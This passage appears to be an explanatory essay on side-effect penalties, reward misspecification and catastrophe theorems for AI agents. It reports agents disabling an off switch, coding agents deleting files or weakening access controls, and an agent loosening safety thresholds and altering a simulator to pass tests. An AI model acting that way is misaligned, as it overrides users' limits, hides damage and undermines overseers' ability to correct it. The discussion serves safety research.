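A general penalty on large changes can miss harms that involve little change. When the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer, the shop can still pay her next week, so a measure that counts only irreversible changes gives no penalty. The refusal also doesn't differ from the inaction baseline, since she would go unpaid if the agent did nothing. Paying her, however, may be hard to reverse, so a general penalty could discourage the refund and allow the refusal.

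Whether a penalty covers all changes or only lost options also matters. In another grid world, the agent could disable an off switch. With the never-acted baseline, it did so under the penalties that covered only losses, but not under those that also covered gains. However, penalising gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people want.

Attainable utility preservation, a related method, replaces reachable states with a set of extra goals and penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue each one. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that it requires knowing the best achievable score on every extra goal and has no principled way to choose the penalty weight. They instead use scores from several overseers and adjust the weight after each decision, much as one would update a Lagrange multiplier.

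Other papers keep parts of the earlier designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a penalty of the attainable-utility kind above the agent's task but below obeying commands and keeping the off switch available.

Much of the newer work measures side effects without proposing a general penalty. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies "harmful success", in which a coding agent finishes a harmless task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. The user may see the finished task and assume nothing went wrong. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, so if the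 reward had depended only on success, about one in eight of the rewarded runs would have had unauthorised side effects.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* checks whether an agent made changes that the user hadn't authorised. This suggests a third kind of list, one of permitted changes. Such a list can catch harms that nobody thought to name, if those harms alter something the software records. It wouldn't catch a misleading sentence in a reply that the agent had permission to send.

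### How much information would a safe reward need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a far more capable agent, which knows exactly how its environment works and chooses whichever policy scores highest on an imperfect reward. The reward is "consequentialist", meaning it depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about.

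They call performance catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a threshold, V†, set between the values of two cases. In the first, an untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a reward must contain to keep performance above the threshold:

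information ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ v)

Here v is slightly above the average value of maximising a random reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are, and grows as v gets closer to zero. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest attainability of any single outcome. The factor 1/p appears because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it. If only one in a million safe outcomes is attainable, the designer needs to identify roughly a million of them.

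With V† at 0.5, v at 0.001 and p at one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That much information would be easy to supply, but a reward that meets the minimum isn't necessarily safe. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. Their practical conclusion depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

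The result also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An agent that learns it is wrong to keep one customer's $40 would then learn nothing about whether it is wrong to keep the next customer's. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups of equal value. The same formula applies, but p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that p could stay tiny because similar outcomes will tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

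That argument seems weak for refunds. If a card payment fails, the shop can send a bank transfer or a cheque, so some outcome in the group "the customer gets her $40" is nearly always attainable. With p at 0.9 and the other figures unchanged, the minimum falls from 4 million bits to fewer than 5. The argument is more plausible for an agent that runs a large organisation for years, because one obstacle might block every acceptable result.

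Both theorems also assume that what people value is unrelated to what the agent can attain. Real designers know a good deal about what is possible and write their rewards with that in mind. The theorems therefore identify conditions under which an imperfect reward leads to catastrophe when an agent is highly capable, but they don't show that those conditions hold for any existing system.

### Extending the list and stopping early

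People who favour penalising named harms can reply that the list doesn't need to be complete at the start. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent for an electricity grid that earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could penalise both acts, and the researchers agree that designers can usually rule out any particular failure once someone has identified it. But they object that there are too many possible failures to identify in advance.

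Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the reward during training can work, at least in theory. In one version, the designer repeatedly rewards the attribute people most need more of together with the one they can most easily spare, and holds everything else fixed. In the staffing example, the shop would first reward speed and privacy while keeping accuracy at 2 hours, which gives speed and privacy 4 hours each. It would then reward speed and accuracy, which gives them 3 hours each and leaves privacy at 4. Repeating this moves the split towards equal hours, the best possible result.

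This procedure requires the designer to know about privacy, compare its value with the value of the other tasks, and stop the agent from changing anything the current reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that, without strong assumptions about how the agent behaves between updates, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the agent off immediately.

Stopping the optimisation early is simpler. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a reward containing very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises it. Goldilocks' Law, as they call this, is encouraging for current systems, which developers often train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning, though the researchers leave open whether such systems are safe. The designer can't work out from the law when to stop. In the staffing table, the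 best time is soon after the second row, but the reward keeps rising. Only someone who checks privacy would notice that the total had begun to fall.

Both replies are strongest for harms that are discovered quickly and can be put right. A shop that discovers wrongful refusals can pay the customers, apologise and add a penalty before the next round of training. If the agent sends a customer's medical records to a stranger, a new penalty may protect other people, but it can't make those records private again. A general penalty on irreversible changes is most useful for harms like this one, so a shop could reasonably use it alongside its list of named harms.
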